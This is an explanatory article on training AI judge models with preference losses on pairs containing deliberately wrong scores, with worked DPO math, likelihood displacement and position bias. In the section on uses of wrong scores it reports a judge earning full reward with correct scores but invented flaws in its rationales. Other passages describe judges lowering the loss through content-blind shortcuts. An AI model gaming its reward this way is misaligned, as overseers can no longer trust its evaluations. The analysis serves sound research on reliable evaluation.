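# Training AI judges on deliberately wrong scores: swapping, adding and subtracting points

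## Judges, scores and why anyone trains on wrong evaluations

An AI judge is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. It receives an instruction, one or more answers and usually a rubric describing what each grade means. It then writes an evaluation, normally a few sentences of explanation (the rationale) followed by a score or a verdict. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, do badly on open-ended writing. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists graders, critics, verifiers, examiners and reward models among the roles that judges now fill.

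Judges usually either grade a single answer on a scale or compare two answers. The scale is commonly 1 to 5, but sometimes 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. In a comparison, the judge scores both answers or names the better one, and some comparisons allow a tie. Earlier work reviewed by Gu and colleagues found that language models are closer to human opinion when they compare answers than when they score them. Users seem to want scores anyway. *Atla Selene Mini*, a technical report on a small judge from the company Atla, mentions more than 100 user interviews in which people preferred scores for practical work because a score can express degree.

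Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases. Answer A explains that the Moon's orbit changes how much of its sunlit half faces the Earth, but leaves out how long a cycle takes. Its reference score, which is the score the training data treats as correct, is 4 out of 5. Answer B describes the sequence of phases correctly but wrongly attributes them to the Earth's shadow, and its reference score is 2. Reference scores come from people or from a stronger model. A good judge should score A close to 4 and B close to 2, or choose A if it has to pick the better answer.

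### Judges and scalar reward models

The older tool for this job is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number for an answer and writes no text. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer, the value head, to a language model, then train it on pairs of answers labeled to show which one people preferred. The standard training loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for the two answers, the probability that people prefer A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two numbers. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference, so if people preferred A, training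 raises r(A) relative to r(B).

A judge takes more compute to run than a scalar reward model because it writes a rationale before giving a score. The extra text adds little accuracy, at least in the comparison that Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) ran on three private datasets in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*. Their judge, Con-J, picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time on creative writing, against 69.4% for a scalar model trained on the same preferences. The figures were 85.0% and 84.8% on mathematics, and 70.1% and 69.4% on code, differences too small to be statistically significant. The clearer gain is that a person can read the rationale and check it.

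Developers also use judges to supply the reward when they train other models, so errors in the judge become errors in that training. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had their largest judge score a smaller model's answers on a five-point scale, then trained the smaller model to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones. The trained model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 42.5% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark, compared with 40.5% and 39.3% when two conventional reward models did the scoring. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to analyse a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, and used that score as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

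### What imitation leaves out

The obvious way to train a judge is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good evaluations and train the judge to imitate them by raising the probability of their text. People's scores are fairly easy to get, but rationales written by people are expensive. Developers therefore often have a strong model write several evaluations of the same answer and train the judge only on the correct ones, those whose score matches the reference score.

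Ye and colleagues explain intuitively why this falls short. One correct evaluation might find faulty logic in the first answer and pick the second, while a correct evaluation of a different pair finds faulty logic in the second and picks the first. The verdicts are opposite, but the two evaluations share nearly all their words, so a model can mostly imitate both by learning the common phrasing, without learning which answer has the errors. Their ablation fits this explanation. A version of Con-J trained only on correct evaluations scored 54.6%, 64.2% and 63.5% on the three datasets, one or two points above the untrained model and far below the full method on the first two. The test may slightly understate how well imitation works, though, because Con-J's correct evaluations came from the same model that then trained on them, so it had little new to copy.

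*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a more direct measurement, though for mathematical reasoning rather than judging. It tracks the probability of incorrect solutions as a model is trained only on correct ones.

The incorrect solutions also became more probable, ending up close in probability to the correct ones. Adding the incorrect solutions to the loss, as texts to be made less probable, reversed this.

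Judges are usually trained on wrong evaluations with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of a chosen text relative to a rejected one. Wang and colleagues added DPO to imitation and measured what each contributed to a judge with 8 billion parameters (8B). Its average accuracy at comparing two answers was 71.3% before training, 73.2% after imitation alone and 80.9% with the full method. When it scored answers on a scale, its average correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.55 to 0.66 with imitation alone and to 0.68 with the full method. In that experiment, the wrong evaluations produced most of the gain in comparison but very little of the gain in scoring, which weakens the case for using them to fix scores.

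*Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024) reports two experiments that Atla had run in October 2024, when the choice of loss for judges was an open question. Atla first trained a 70B judge by imitation alone. The judge improved on tasks resembling its training data, but on unfamiliar tasks it did worse than Atla's baseline, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a blind comparison, Atla's staff preferred the baseline's rationales in five out of six kinds of task. The trained judge had overfit, and its rationales looked very much like its training data.

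Atla then trained three 8B judges on the same two datasets: one by imitation (SFT), one with DPO, and one with a combined loss that adds the two together. The post calls the combined loss "relative preference optimization" but describes a rather different method under that name. The average correlation with reference scores was 0.43 for imitation, 0.43 for DPO and 0.49 for the combined loss. DPO alone did best on one comparison benchmark, with 98.89% accuracy, and the combined loss did best on another, with 81.96%. On BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark unlike the training data, even the judge trained with the combined loss scored slightly below the untrained model.

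These are small experiments from a company blog, and they compare losses rather than ways of making wrong evaluations. Still, DPO alone did no better than imitation on the average correlation, so any improvement in scoring from the rejected evaluations came when the model also learned to imitate the chosen ones. Atla kept the combined loss for *Atla Selene Mini* (2025).

Much judge training has moved to reinforcement learning, where the judge writes its own evaluations and is rewarded when the score or verdict is right. *JudgePanel* (2026) lists JudgeLRM, Think-J, CompassJudger-2 and J1 among the judges trained this way. Some judges still train on pairs of evaluations. *FairJudge* (2026) applies DPO to pairs in which a stronger judge wrote the chosen evaluation and the current judge, or a weaker one, wrote the rejected evaluation.

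### Swapping, adding and subtracting

A training pair for a judge consists of two evaluations of the same answer, or of the same two answers. The chosen evaluation is the better one, normally the one with the reference score, and the rejected evaluation is the worse one. The rejected evaluation can be a sampled error, meaning a wrong evaluation that a model produced on its own, but sampling does not always produce one. Ye and colleagues sampled eight evaluations for each pair of answers, and sometimes all eight had the same verdict, so they could not be paired.

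Score perturbation gets around this by changing the reference score according to a rule. For the two answers about the Moon, the three common rules give these rejected scores, with the signed error (the wrong score minus the reference score) in brackets:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference scores) | 4 | 2 | A |
| Swap the scores | 2 (−2) | 4 (+2) | B |
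| Add one point | 5 (+1) | 3 (+1) | A |
| Subtract one point | 3 (−1) | 1 (−1) | A |

Swapping two answers' scores makes the judge wrong about which answer is better. Adding a point to both scores, or subtracting one from both, keeps the ranking but makes the judge too generous or too harsh. If the judge only names a winner, there are no points to add or subtract, and a swap means reversing the verdict without changing the order in which the answers appear.

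Most judges write a rationale as well as a score, so a rejected evaluation usually contains both. One training pair in *Atla Selene Mini* is about an author's note that was meant to be humorous but contains no humour. The chosen evaluation points this out and gives a 1, while the rejected one praises the note's light-hearted tone and gives a 3. Atla picked the wrong score by rule, then prompted a model to argue for it.

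### Three uses of a wrong score

Training can use wrong scores in quite different ways, and results about one use don't carry over to the others.

The wrong evaluation is the rejected side of a pair. The loss always compares it with the evaluation that gives A a 4, and training makes the judge less likely to produce it relative to that one.

A wrong evaluation can also serve as an "incorrect" example for a model that checks evaluations, which should then report that the score is wrong. Shao and colleagues needed such a checker because their judge could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct score while inventing the flaws. They had mathematicians rate the judge's analyses and trained a "meta-verifier" on the ratings. After they added the meta-verifier's rating to the judge's reward, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85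 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The judge produced the wrong evaluations in that work, and nobody altered scores to create them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, includes a similar prompt for checking, among other things, whether an evaluation's score matches the defects listed in it.

The 2 can also end up in the data as a mistaken training target, with nothing to mark it as wrong, so the model learns to give A a 2. This is ordinary label noise, and there is a separate literature on how much of it a reward model can tolerate. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on labels recording how strongly people preferred one answer to another, and corrupted the labels in two ways. When they moved labels one level up or down at random, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark stayed between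 0.808 and 0.846, even with every label moved, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. Replacing labels with random ones lowered accuracy more, to 0.757 when half were random and to 0.532, about chance, when all were. The one-level shifts largely cancelled out because half went up and half went down. Shifts from a rule that always adds a point would not cancel out, so the first result doesn't show that such a rule is harmless.

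Accuracy may also be a poor measure of the damage wrong labels do. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on a random share of answer pairs before training two scalar reward models. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's reward margin, the average gap between its scores for the better and the worse answer. Halving the larger model's margin took about 33%. Yet with 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. At 30%, swaps on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swaps on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Real mistakes are probably more like the harmful kind, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes label disagreement as higher for complex or ambiguous prompts.

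A scalar reward model cannot directly use a rejected evaluation, because it outputs a number and no text. DPO trains a judge on two evaluations of the same answer and needs the model's probability for each text. A scalar model is trained on pairs of answers, with a loss that pushes down the number for the worse answer. If a developer derives the preference labels from swapped scores, "A over B" becomes "B over A", which is label noise again. If the developer adds a point to each score, giving 5 and 3, the label is still "A over B" and the Bradley-Terry loss does not change. The developer could design a loss that pushes the model's number for A away from 2, but anyone who knows that the right score is 4 can train towards 4 directly.

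Score perturbation also differs from changing the answer, because it makes the evaluation false but leaves the answer as it was. For example, a developer might change answer A's score from 4 to 2. If the developer inserted a factual error into A instead, the answer would be worse, and a lower score might be correct.

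## What the training loss learns from two different numbers

When a developer changes only the score, the chosen and rejected evaluations can be identical apart from one digit. The loss formula almost entirely determines what a judge learns from such a pair.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed DPO as a way of training a language model on preferences without first building a reward model. The loss for one pair is

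L = −log σ(m)

m = β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

where

- x is everything the judge receives: the instruction, the answer to grade and the rubric;
- y⁺ is the chosen evaluation and y⁻ the rejected one;
- π(y|x) is the probability that the judge writes evaluation y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words, parts of words or digits);
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the judge from before DPO began;
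- β is a positive constant, often 0.1, and a larger β keeps the judge closer to the frozen copy;
- σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, and log is the natural logarithm.

The margin m measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen evaluation relative to the rejected one. At the start, the judge and its frozen copy are the same model, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The loss falls as m rises but never reaches zero. Each training step raises log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) with a weight of β × σ(−m), which is largest when the judge has the order wrong and shrinks as the margin grows.

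The loss depends only on a difference, so it can fall while the chosen evaluation becomes less probable, provided the rejected one drops faster. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* therefore adds a second term:

L + α × [−log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺|]

Here |y⁺| is the number of tokens in the chosen evaluation, and α sets the weight of the new term, which is ordinary imitation of the chosen text. Atla kept this combined loss for *Atla Selene Mini*, with α = 1. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and its formula does not divide by length.

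### One rationale, two scores

Suppose an answer has a reference score of 3. The chosen evaluation consists of a rationale c followed by a 3, and the rejected evaluation consists of the same rationale followed by a 4. The probability of each text is the probability of the rationale times the probability of the score that follows it. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log π(c, 3|x) = log π(c|x) + log π(3|x, c)

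log π(c, 4|x) = log π(c|x) + log π(4|x, c)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log π(c|x), and the same happens for the frozen copy. Only the two score probabilities remain.

They simplify further. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. So log π(3|x, c) is z₃ − log S, where z₃ is the logit of "3" and S is that sum. Both scores follow exactly the same text, which means that S is the same for both and cancels. If z₃⁰ and z₄⁰ are the frozen copy's logits, the margin is

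m = β × [(z₃ − z₄) − (z₃⁰ − z₄⁰)]

The loss therefore depends only on how far the difference between two logits has moved since training began. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the gradient of the DPO loss for every logit in the chosen and the rejected text, and applying it here confirms this. The gradients for all tokens other than "3" and "4" cancel. Gradient descent raises z₃ and lowers z₄ by equal amounts proportional to β × σ(−m).

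The rationale gets no direct training signal from this pair. If the judge gives the answer a 4 because it overlooked a missing fact, the pair won't teach it to look for that fact. The pair does address the mistake of pointing out the missing fact in the rationale and then giving a 4 anyway. Training on such pairs teaches a judge how to turn a rationale into a number, which is useful but quite a small part of grading.

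The loss doesn't directly compare a 3 with a 1, 2 or 5. The formula also leaves out the numerical distance between the scores, although some variants of DPO require a larger margin when that distance is larger.

In practice the cancellation is not quite exact. An evaluation often has a closing bracket or an end marker after the score, and those tokens follow different text in the two evaluations. A trained judge predicts them with near certainty, so they contribute little. Training can also change the rationale without any direct signal, because the same parameters produce every token. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) shows that, for a small step, a token's log-probability changes in proportion to the dot product of its own gradient and the gradient of the margin. That product is rarely exactly zero, so the rationale's wording may change, but nothing in the loss favours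 better rationales.

### One training step in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1 and the untrained judge gives the five scores the probabilities in the second column below. The wrong score, 4, has a higher probability than the right one, 3.

At the start, σ(−m) is 0.5, so the gradient has size 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on each of the two logits. If, for simplicity, training updates the logits directly with a step size of 1, z₃ rises by 0.05, z₄ falls by 0.05, and the loss goes from 0.693 to 0.688. The last column shows the probabilities after many such steps, when z₃ − z₄ has grown by 10.

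| Score | Before training | After one step | After the difference grows by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.318 | 0.9955 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.0022 |

After one step, the probabilities of 2 and 5 rise slightly because the 4 loses more probability than the 3 gains. The 5 stays exactly five times as probable as the 1 throughout, because the pair contains no information about either score.

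The judge begins to prefer the 3 once the difference has grown by 0.51, when the loss is still 0.668. In the last column, the judge gives the right score a probability above 99%, but the margin is only 1 and the loss's gradient with respect to the margin is still 54% of its initial size. With β at 0.1, DPO keeps widening the gap long after the judge has the order right, which matters if the gap is widening for the wrong reason.

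### Putting the score first

Some judges write the score before the rationale. The two evaluations might then be a 3 followed by rationale c and a 4 followed by the same rationale. The words are still the same, but they no longer follow the same text, so their probabilities don't cancel. The margin becomes

m = β × [change in (z₃ − z₄) + change in (log π(c|x, 3) − log π(c|x, 4))]

where each change is relative to the frozen copy. The loss now acts on the rationale, by making it more probable after a 3 and less probable after a 4. That could teach the judge to write explanations that fit its scores.

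It also gives the judge a way to lower the loss without getting better at scoring. Suppose the rationale has 120 tokens, and training makes each of them 0.2 log units more probable (about 1.22 times as probable) after the 3 relative to the 4. Together, these increases add 24 to the bracket and 2.4 to the margin. The gradient on the score logits then has size β × σ(−2.4), a sixth of what it was at the start, even if the logits haven't changed. This judge picks the score for a new answer before it writes the rationale, so a rationale that fits the score better doesn't improve the score.

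This is only arithmetic, and a real judge might well learn the score first, since the score is a single token and the rationale is long. But a falling loss is weak evidence that the scores have improved, so a developer using this format should check their accuracy separately.

### What a judge can learn without reading the answer

A judge could also lower the loss by learning that some numbers tend to be right and others wrong, regardless of the answer's content. How much this can lower the loss depends on how often each number appears as the right score and as the wrong score in the training pairs.

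Let P(a) be the share of answers with reference score a, and let q(b|a) be the probability that the perturbation rule changes an a into a b. Pairs with a chosen and b rejected then have frequency P(a)q(b|a), and pairs with b chosen and a rejected have frequency P(b)q(a|b). Let u be the change in the logit difference between a and b since training began, and suppose this change is the same for every answer. The average loss on these pairs is proportional to

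−P(a)q(b|a) × log σ(βu) − P(b)q(a|b) × log σ(−βu)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is lowest when σ(βu) equals the share of these pairs in which a is the chosen score. Solving for βu gives

βu = log[P(a)q(b|a) / P(b)q(a|b)]

The same expression appears in an older statistical method. *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (Ceylan and Gutmann, 2018) trains a model to tell real data from altered copies, and proves that the best possible classifier computes this ratio. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the ratio of the two orders is the target of the Bradley-Terry loss for preference data in general.

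The formula holds when the rule chooses the rejected score from the reference score alone, the chosen and rejected texts differ only in a final score, and training runs to convergence with only the DPO loss. The judge must also be able to fit each pair of scores freely. A judge that shifts the logit of each score by a fixed amount can't always do this, because its changes from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 must add up to its change from 1 to 3. Pukdee and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists only when the ratio can be written as h(a)/h(b) for some positive function h. Otherwise training settles on a compromise that gives more weight to more frequent pairs.

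If a perturbation rule is symmetric, so that a score of a is changed to b with the same probability as a score of b is changed to a, then q cancels, as Ceylan and Gutmann point out for their method. The formula reduces to log[P(a)/P(b)], and the content-blind rule is to prefer common scores. If 3 is twice as common as 4, βu is log 2, or 0.693, and with β at 0.1, u is 6.93. That multiplies the odds of a 3 over a 4 by 2¹⁰, about a thousand. Dividing by β raises the ratio to the power 1/β, so a small β turns a mild imbalance into a strong preference, at least at convergence.

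The rule in *Atla Selene Mini* is a real example. The report describes the rejected score as 2 points away from the right one, but in its example a reference score of 2 becomes a 4 or a 5, so the rule seems to be "at least 2 points away". On a scale from 1 to 5, a 1 can then become a 3, 4 or 5, and a 5 can become a 1, 2 or 3, while 2, 3 and 4 have only two possible replacements each. If all five reference scores are equally common, the ratio for 3 over 1 is 1.5, because a 3 becomes a 1 half of the time but a 1 becomes a 3 only a third of the time. The ratio is the same for every possible pair of a middle score (2, 3 or 4) over an end score (1 or 5), and it is 1 for all the other pairs. Setting h to 1.5 for the middle scores and 1 for the end scores gives exactly these ratios.

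A judge can take a shortcut in this scheme by avoiding the ends of the scale, but the shortcut is right in only 60% of pairs that set a middle score against an end score. Following it perfectly lowers the average loss from 0.693 to about 0.680, whereas a judge that reads the answers could bring the loss close to zero. The calculation applies directly only to evaluations without a rationale, which make up 30% of Atla's training pairs. Atla also trained for a single pass over the data with a low learning rate and the added likelihood term, so its judge probably stopped far short of this optimum.

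A rule that only ever adds a point is much worse. It never turns a 4 into a 3, so q(3|4) is 0 and the formula gives infinity. This is a known property of Bradley-Terry models. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates Ford's 1957 theorem that a finite best fit exists only if a chain of preferences leads from every item to every other. When the lower number always wins, the chains run in only one direction. The judge can then drive the loss towards zero just by preferring lower numbers, and as the loss shrinks, training does less to make it read the answer.

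### How the chosen text can lose probability

In the worked example the 3 could only gain, because training moved the two logits independently. A real network can't move logits independently, because it computes each one as the dot product of the token's output vector and the same hidden vector, which represents the text so far. If the output vectors stay fixed, a training step moves the hidden vector in the direction W₃ − W₄, where W₃ and W₄ are the output vectors of the two scores. Every other token's logit then changes according to how well its output vector lines up with that direction.

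A toy model shows how a pair that only records that 3 is better than 4 can teach the judge to give low scores. Suppose the output vector for score s is (1, s), so that the network represents scores as points on a line. Then W₃ − W₄ is (0, −1), and a step in that direction lowers the logit of each score in proportion to s. The gap between 3 and 4 widens, as the loss requires, but the logits of 1 and 2 also rise relative to that of 3. With the starting probabilities from the table, the average score is 3.58. The probability of 3 rises until that average has fallen to 3, then falls as probability shifts to 2 and 1. The output vectors of real digits surely differ in more ways, so the toy model exaggerates the effect.

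In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in real models, with words in place of scores. The preferred text became less probable even as the loss fell, which they call likelihood displacement. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more probable. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained included other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. Their theory predicts a larger fall when the two tokens' output vectors are more alike. The vectors for 3 and 4 seem likely to be alike, though the experiments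 didn't include digits.

For longer texts, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a simple condition. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After a small step, the changes are proportional to

chosen: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

If |g⁺|² is 4, |g⁻|² is 9 and the dot product is 5, the chosen text changes by −1 and the rejected text by −4. Both lose probability, but the margin between them grows by 3. The chosen text loses probability whenever the dot product exceeds |g⁺|², and texts that share more tokens tend to have a larger dot product.

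Where the two texts differ also matters. In simplified models, Yuan and colleagues found that if only the last token differs, the chosen text gains probability and the rejected text loses it. If the difference comes earlier and the same words follow it, both texts are likely to lose probability. This favours putting the score last, although the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues show that the chosen text can still lose probability then.

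Researchers disagree about which pairs make the chosen text lose the most probability. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) saw this loss when the two texts differed by only a few edits. Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen text becomes less probable than it was under the frozen copy. Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits was a poor predictor of the loss in ordinary preference data. Their measure, CHES, predicted its size much better. CHES adds up the hidden vectors along each text, takes the dot product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the chosen sum. But it can't rank pairs that share a rationale and end in different scores, because the hidden vectors that enter the sums are identical in the two texts and the result is always zero.

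Structured data extraction may be a closer parallel to score perturbation. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce records in which the rejected and chosen outputs can differ by a single wrong label. They warn that DPO can spread its updates over formatting that doesn't matter while the correct label becomes less probable. Because of the cancellation shown above, the updates can directly affect formatting only after the first difference. Their method adds a likelihood term only for important tokens that the model is unsure of. On a dataset of scientific abstracts, it improved the labels and links by 11.59% relative to supervised training.

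Ordinary pairs of texts have the same problem, sometimes severely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on human preferences about conversations. The margin grew by 14.45 log units, but the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less probable. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell even more. Some of the overlap comes from common words. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that in one dataset, 69 token types, mostly function words and punctuation, made up 85.9% of what chosen and rejected answers had in common. Leaving frequent tokens out of the margin made the two gradients less alike and raised one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.7% to 52.8%.

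The fall can also be very uneven within a text. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of it to a few outlier tokens. The average log-probability of a judge's evaluation could therefore look normal while that of the score token drops sharply, so a developer should track the score token separately.

### What the added likelihood term repairs

The likelihood term pushes up every token of the chosen evaluation and, at each position, pushes down every alternative in proportion to its current probability. In a pair with a shared rationale, this fills both gaps that DPO leaves. The rationale gets a training signal, and raising the score 3 now pushes down 1, 2 and 5 as well as 4. In the toy model with scores on a line, the term begins to pull the judge back as soon as its average score drops below 3. When a rule only ever adds a point, the term also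 limits the content-blind drift towards low scores, because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct 4s approaches zero. It can't keep the probability of a correct 5 from falling, though, because the rule can't add a point to a 5, so 5 is never the chosen score in such a pair.

The same α can give a weak or a strong repair, depending on whether the likelihood term is divided by the evaluation's length and how long the evaluation is. With the starting probabilities from the table, an evaluation of 150 tokens, α = 1 and division by length, the likelihood term pushes z₃ up with a force of 0.7/150, or about 0.005, compared with 0.05 from DPO. With α = 0.2 and no division, as Yu and colleagues write it, the force is 0.14, nearly three times that of DPO. If the evaluation is only a score and an end marker, α = 1 with division by length gives 0.35, so training is largely imitation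 at first.

The clearest experimental support comes from mathematics, not judging. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* reports that the chosen solutions lost probability under plain DPO and gained it with the added likelihood term. After one round of training on the same pairs, accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark of school mathematics was 61.8% without the term and 73.1% with it. Supervised training on the chosen solutions followed by plain DPO reached only 60.3%. Mouiche and Bahi likewise found that extra supervised training beforehand left the fall in the chosen answers' probability almost unchanged, at 12.2 log units. It seems that the likelihood term has to be applied during DPO, while the chosen answers are losing probability.

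There is less evidence for judges. Andrei reports that training with imitation alone made both accurate and inaccurate judgments more probable, while the combined loss made accurate judgments more probable and inaccurate ones less probable. This fits the higher correlation that Atla measured for the combined loss, but the post doesn't include how the probabilities changed under DPO alone, and that comparison would isolate the effect of the added term.

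The likelihood term may not be the best remedy. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, mostly on pairs in which both answers were refusals, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a likelihood term prevented the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, as measured by a length-adjusted version of CHES, raised the refusal rate more. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps them and trains in a planned order, and it did better on general conversation data than DPO-Positive, the likelihood term or CHES filtering.

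Filtering helps little when every pair consists of one rationale with two different scores, because the two sides of each pair are nearly identical by design. The developer can write a separate rationale for the wrong score to make them less alike, but the judge can then learn from the wording as well as the number.

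## Swapping the scores of two answers

Swapping the scores doesn't change anything the judge reads. For the two Moon answers, the chosen evaluation ends in "A: 4, B: 2" and the rejected one in "A: 2, B: 4". If the judge only names a winner, the chosen evaluation ends in "A is better" and the rejected one in "B is better".

The two verdicts differ in a single token, so with a shared rationale the DPO loss directly widens only the gap between the logits of "A" and "B". If the judge may also declare a tie, the pair contains no comparison between A and a tie. The two score lines differ in two tokens, and only the first simplifies in the same way. If z₄ and z₂ are the logits for A's score, the log-probabilities of the two evaluations differ by

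(z₄ − z₂) + log π(2|x, c, 4) − log π(4|x, c, 2)

The last two terms concern B's score, which follows a 4 in one evaluation and a 2 in the other. The judge can therefore also lower the loss by learning which second score usually follows each first score. That helps only if the better answer tends to be in a particular position.

Developers also swap scores to create additional correct training data. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained judges to imitate scores and explanations from GPT-4. Their "swap augmentation" reverses the order of the two answers along with their scores. It also swaps the answer numbers in the explanation, since a remark about "Answer 1" would otherwise describe the wrong text.

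| Operation | Answers in order | Scores in order | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 4, 2 | Right |
| Score perturbation by swapping | A, B | 2, 4 | Wrong |
| Swap augmentation | B, A | 2, 4 | Right |

The same scores are wrong in the second row but right in the third. A developer who reverses the answers but forgets to reverse the scores creates a mislabeled target instead of an augmented example. The two operations still work well together. If the data contain both orders of every pair, each with its own swapped evaluation, then "4, 2" is the chosen text exactly as often as "2, 4".

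### Order without level

The swapped pair shows that scores of 4 and 2 are better than 2 and 4. It doesn't compare 4 and 2 with scores that put the answers in the right order but are both a point too high (5 and 3) or a point too low (3 and 1).

A small model of a judge makes this exact. Suppose the judge draws each score from a bell-shaped spread around a centre, μ_A for answer A and μ_B for answer B, with the same width τ for both, and that the first score doesn't influence the second. The log-probability of giving A a score of s is then −(s − μ_A)²/2τ² plus a constant. If the reference scores are a and b, the squares cancel and leave

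log [π(a, b) / π(b, a)] = (a − b)(μ_A − μ_B) / τ²

The loss depends only on the difference between the centres. A judge centred on 4 and 2 has the same loss as one centred on 5 and 3. A judge centred on 5 and 1 has a lower loss than either, although both of its scores are a point off, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Real judges are less rigid than this and can learn about particular pairs of scores. But any information about the level has to come from outside the swap, most obviously from the added likelihood term.

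One clear advantage of swapping over other rules is that the chosen and rejected evaluations contain the same two numbers, so both sum to 6. Every number therefore appears equally often in the chosen and rejected evaluations, and a judge gains nothing by preferring common scores or low totals.

The developer can't choose the size of the error, because it always equals the gap between the two scores. Swapping a 5 and a 1 makes two errors of four points, swapping a 4 and a 3 makes two errors of one point, and swapping a 3 and a 3 makes no error. If the reference scores were independent and equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, 20% of pairs would be ties and yield no example, 32% would yield one-point errors, and only 8% would yield four-point errors. Answers to the same question probably have more similar scores than that, so ties would be more common. Plain DPO also gives a swapped 4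 and 3 the same weight as a swapped 5 and 1, though the reference scores of the closer pair are more likely to be in the wrong order before the swap.

Swapping also always produces errors in the same direction, with the better answer scored too low and the worse one too high. The rejected evaluations therefore never include the mistake of a judge that scores every answer too high.

### When the better answer comes first 60% of the time

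Suppose a developer collects pairs in which the better answer happens to come first 60% of the time. Every label is correct. The swap treats both orders alike, so the formula for content-blind rules reduces to the ratio of the two shares:

βu = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

Here u is the change in the log-odds of favouring the first answer. With β at 0.1, u is 4.05, which multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A judge that was undecided about a pair before training picks the first answer 98% of the time afterwards. With imitation alone, it would pick that answer 60% of the time. As before, these figures hold for plain DPO at convergence.

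The shortcut lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, so a judge that can read the answers can lower it much more by reading them. Position matters when the content doesn't clearly favour either answer. At the optimum, the judge combines odds of 1.5 to 1 for the first answer with the odds it gets from the content. It picks the second answer if the content favours that answer by 3 to 1, but picks the first if the content favours the second by only 1.2 to 1. This is consistent with earlier work: *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a finding that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

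A held-out set with the same 60% placement won't reveal the problem. A judge that recognises the better answer in half of all pairs and picks the first answer in the rest scores 80% on the developer's data and 75% when placement is balanced. A second judge that guessed from the content of the difficult pairs, and kept its guess when the order changed, could also score 75%. Showing each judge every pair in both orders distinguishes them, because the first is right both times on 50% of pairs and the second on 75%. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for images, notes that any pair whose verdict depends on order contributes exactly 50% to an accuracy averaged over both orders.

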